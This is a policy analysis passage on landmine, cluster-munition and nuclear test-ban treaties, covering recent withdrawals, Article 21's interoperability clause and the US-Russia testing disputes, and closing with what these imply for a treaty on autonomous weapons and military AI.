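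New use of mines is more common. The 2025 report recorded use by the governments of Russia and Myanmar, and cited reports that Iran and North Korea had laid mines along their borders. It also found growing signs that Ukraine had used them. Armed groups laid mines in at least 13 countries, ten of them parties to the treaty, which shows that a treaty among governments can do little to stop rebels who make their own mines.

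Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,279 people in 2024 and 6,929 in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). About 84% of the 2025 casualties were civilians. These figures need careful handling because many of the victims were hurt or killed by explosives that armies had left behind years earlier. In Syria the number of casualties rose by more than half, to 1,602, largely because civilians were returning to places where fighting had stopped.

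Casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines are a somewhat better guide to what armies do. ICBL-CMC found that these casualties tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, the highest number since 2011. Old mines caused some of them, but the rise fits the evidence of new use by Russia and Myanmar.

The Mine Ban Treaty has had its largest effects on its own members, which have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Global Rift notes that the number of states with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. Those benefits did not depend on any great power joining. A weaker text written to attract the United States might have lost some of them, which is why Canada and its partners refused American requests for exceptions in 1997.

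### Why Russia's neighbours left

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined, leaving the treaty with 162 parties. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had jointly recommended leaving, saying that military threats to the NATO members that border Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased".

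Eight parties to the treaty had land borders with Russia, and five of them have left. None of the more than 150 other parties has withdrawn. Ukraine, one of the eight, told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during the war, which the other parties say the treaty does not allow. The remaining two, Norway and Belarus, have not tried to leave or suspend it, and Belarus is Russia's ally.

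This pattern suggests that an outside power can weaken a treaty just by using the banned weapon near the treaty's members. American conduct may have contributed to the withdrawals, since the United States sent mines to Ukraine four months before the ministers' recommendation and showed that a leading democracy would supply them. But members far from Russia saw the same American example and stayed in the treaty, so Russia's war explains the withdrawals better.

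It is less clear that mines had become militarily necessary. Latvia's armed forces advised against withdrawal in January 2024, when their commander said more modern weapons could have the same or a greater effect. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was "currently no need" to leave. Finland's armed forces had reached a similar view in 2022. When Finland's prime minister announced the withdrawal in April 2025, he said the country faced no immediate military threat and wanted to prepare for changes more flexibly.

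The five governments may have learned something from Ukraine that was missing from earlier assessments. They may also have wanted to show resolve to Russia and their own voters, or to avoid keeping a promise that Russia had never made. Norway also borders Russia but joined the states that criticised the withdrawals, so fear of Russia does not by itself determine whether a state withdraws. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines, and Poland has spoken of laying them on its eastern border and possibly exporting them to Ukraine.

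The treaty's exit rule may have encouraged early departures. A party can leave on six months' notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when the notice expires, it must remain until the conflict ends. The rule is meant to keep the ban in force when soldiers are most tempted to break it, but it also gives a state that expects a war a reason to leave while at peace, as these five did.

The remaining members responded mildly at their December 2025 meeting, expressing "regret" and calling the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, objected that this wording was too weak. If social pressure restrains outsiders, it should restrain members even more, but here it changed no government's decision.

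### Cluster munitions and Article 21

Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. Some of these fail to explode and later kill civilians, much as mines do. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans them, and the United States, China and Russia are again outside it.

Armies valued cluster munitions more than landmines, and Erickson finds that sceptical governments won more concessions. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a munition that contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and can electronically destroy or deactivate itself. The drafters thus treated a weapon's ability to find its own target as a humanitarian improvement, and supporters of autonomous weapons still make that argument.

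Another concession concerned allies. Article 1 forbids members to assist anyone in using cluster munitions. The United States had stayed out of the negotiations but warned that such a rule could disrupt joint operations, and several of its allies pressed for protection. Article 21 therefore lets members cooperate militarily with outside states that "might engage in activities prohibited to a State Party". Members must also discourage those states from using the weapons. They still may not use the weapons themselves, or expressly request their use when they have exclusive control over the choice of munition.

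Members disagree about how far this permission goes. Britain, Australia, Canada and Japan have supported the view that Article 21 can override the ban on assistance during joint operations. More than thirty other states say that deliberate assistance remains illegal, and that Article 21 protects a soldier only from liability for serving beside an ally that uses the weapons. On their view, it would probably break the convention if a British tanker crew refuelled an American bomber knowing that it carried cluster bombs.

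National laws have widened the difference. A 2014 Canadian law lets Canadian officers serving with the forces of a state outside the convention direct or authorise activities that may involve cluster munitions. New Zealand's law allows joint operations but does not excuse deliberate help with a banned act. Although both countries are full members, an American commander could ask more of a Canadian officer than of a New Zealander.

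A treaty's members can also change an outsider's conduct, and some of the clearest evidence comes from cluster munitions. In 2010 the United States removed these weapons from Norway and mainland Britain, which no longer wanted them on their territory. It remained free to keep them elsewhere, but it could not easily ignore the countries that hosted its bases, and their control of the land influenced it more than shame did.

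In July 2023 President Biden approved sending cluster shells to Ukraine, and further shipments followed. He had to waive an American restriction on exporting cluster munitions that leave more than 1% of their explosives unexploded. Britain, Canada, New Zealand and Spain expressed opposition or unease. Germany's president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, defended his country's support for the ban but said Germany should not obstruct the United States. German journalists later reported that some of the shells had come from an American depot in Germany. Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions disagree about whether allowing such transit counts as prohibited assistance, so Germany had no agreed obligation to stop it.

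Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and on 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to withdraw. Its government argued that it could not give up a weapon that Russia was using nearby. Twelve days after the withdrawal took effect, Lithuania joined its neighbours in recommending withdrawal from the landmine treaty as well. Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland had never joined the cluster convention, so leaving it also moved Lithuania closer to its neighbours' position.

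### A test ban that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified; India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed; and Russia has withdrawn its ratification.

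The United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test in September 1992, and Congress imposed a moratorium the following month. President Clinton was the first leader to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Later administrations kept the moratorium anyway. States conducted about 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996. Since then, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are confirmed to have tested, most recently in 2017.

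Both theories can explain this. The United States had tested more than a thousand times, far more than China, so a halt preserved its lead in data. Its laboratories could also check warheads with supercomputers, lasers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. But these substitutes cost billions of dollars a year, and the government built them partly because it had decided not to test. In 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers stated that a nuclear explosion would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and so accepted a limit from a treaty that was not yet binding.

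The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States interprets the ban as "zero yield", which prohibits any explosion involving a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, but allows experiments that never reach that point. Russian officials have said they accept the same standard, but American officials have accused Russia since 2019 of conducting very small tests that break it. Monitoring stations readily detect ordinary tests but may miss a small enough explosion in a sealed chamber. The treaty allows inspections of suspected sites only once it is in force.

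In November 2023 President Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He said this matched the American position and that Russia would test only if the United States did. The United States had kept its formal commitment limited for 24 years, and Russia could now do the same without admitting to any plan to test. The American abstention thus weakened Russia's commitment to the treaty but left the ban on testing intact.

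On 30 October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered tests of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin then told officials to prepare proposals for possible Russian tests. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a small nuclear test in June 2020, which China denied. The test-ban treaty's organisation said its monitoring network had recorded nothing consistent with a test explosion, though the network could miss a very small one.

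The United States conducted no nuclear explosions in those months. Trump had justified the order by claiming that others were already testing, which fits Bower's theory, because a government that felt free to test wouldn't need that excuse. The phrase "on an equal basis" could still do lasting damage. If the United States came to believe that its rivals conduct tiny explosions and did the same, the shared ban might remain in name only, with "zero yield" no longer meaning anything.

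### Comparison with military AI

Military AI ranges from drones that choose targets to software that plans supply routes, so no single comparison fits all of it. The table mainly covers weapons and targeting.

| | Landmines and cluster munitions | Nuclear tests | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of violations | High: fragments, wounds and unexploded devices identify the weapon | High, except for very small explosions | Low: a strike may look the same whether a person or software chose the target |
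| Military value | Limited for mines, higher for cluster munitions | Low for states with many past tests | High, and spread over many tasks |
| Stigma | Strong for mines, though weakening since 2022; weaker for cluster munitions | Strong | Some for machines that kill people unaided; little for planning software |
| Ease of verification | Moderate: observers can count stocks and inspect cleared land | Good for ordinary tests | Poor: developers can copy software secretly and change it after an inspection |

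On all four points, military AI is a harder subject than landmines. Campaigners against landmines could point to thousands of survivors and show that the weapon kept harming civilians after wars ended. Erickson argued, before any army was known to use autonomous weapons, that a ban would have to rest on presumed problems rather than established harm. The war in Ukraine has since provided some real cases, but governments can claim that AI makes attacks more precise, which few people ever claimed about landmines.

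The most important difference between landmines and autonomous weapons is their military value. Five governments left the landmine treaty to regain a weapon that some of their own commanders had recently called unnecessary. They would probably be quicker to leave a treaty on autonomous weapons if Russia were using such weapons across the border and their own generals wanted them. Four of the five have also stayed out of the A Coruña declaration, even though it forbids nothing. The first states to leave a new treaty are therefore likely to be neighbours of a great power outside it, and a rule that blocks withdrawal during a war may only make them leave sooner.

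Bower compared the mine ban with the International Criminal Court and found that the court had changed outsiders less, partly because it threatened their sovereignty more and partly because it needed powerful states' help to function. Members of the mine ban can destroy their own stocks and clear their own minefields without American help. A rule on AI targeting might depend on outsiders much as the court does, because it might require logs, software and testing data from the armies and companies that build the systems, most of them in the United States and China.

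Some lessons from the treaties on mines and cluster munitions carry over to autonomous weapons. The United States stayed reluctant to use mines longest where its armed forces had substitutes, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would have a better chance if it left armies other ways to do the same job. For instance, it could ban weapons that select people as targets but allow automatic defences against missiles. Members could also set conditions on what an ally may store at or launch from bases they control, as Norway and Britain did with cluster munitions.

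Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions offers the clearest drafting lesson for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Many likely members of such a treaty fight alongside American forces, and shared targeting software would involve them in American decisions far more often than cluster bombs have. The treaty would need to specify whether a member's officer may approve a target chosen by an ally's system, pass data to that system, or refuel the ally's drones. If the drafters left this open to win over American allies, each member would decide for itself, and some would probably adopt whatever practice made joint operations easiest.

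The landmine treaty's central definition would be harder to borrow. It covers any mine designed to explode through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person", which an engineer can usually establish by examining the device. But a software update could make a drone that targets only vehicles start targeting people, without any visible change to the drone.
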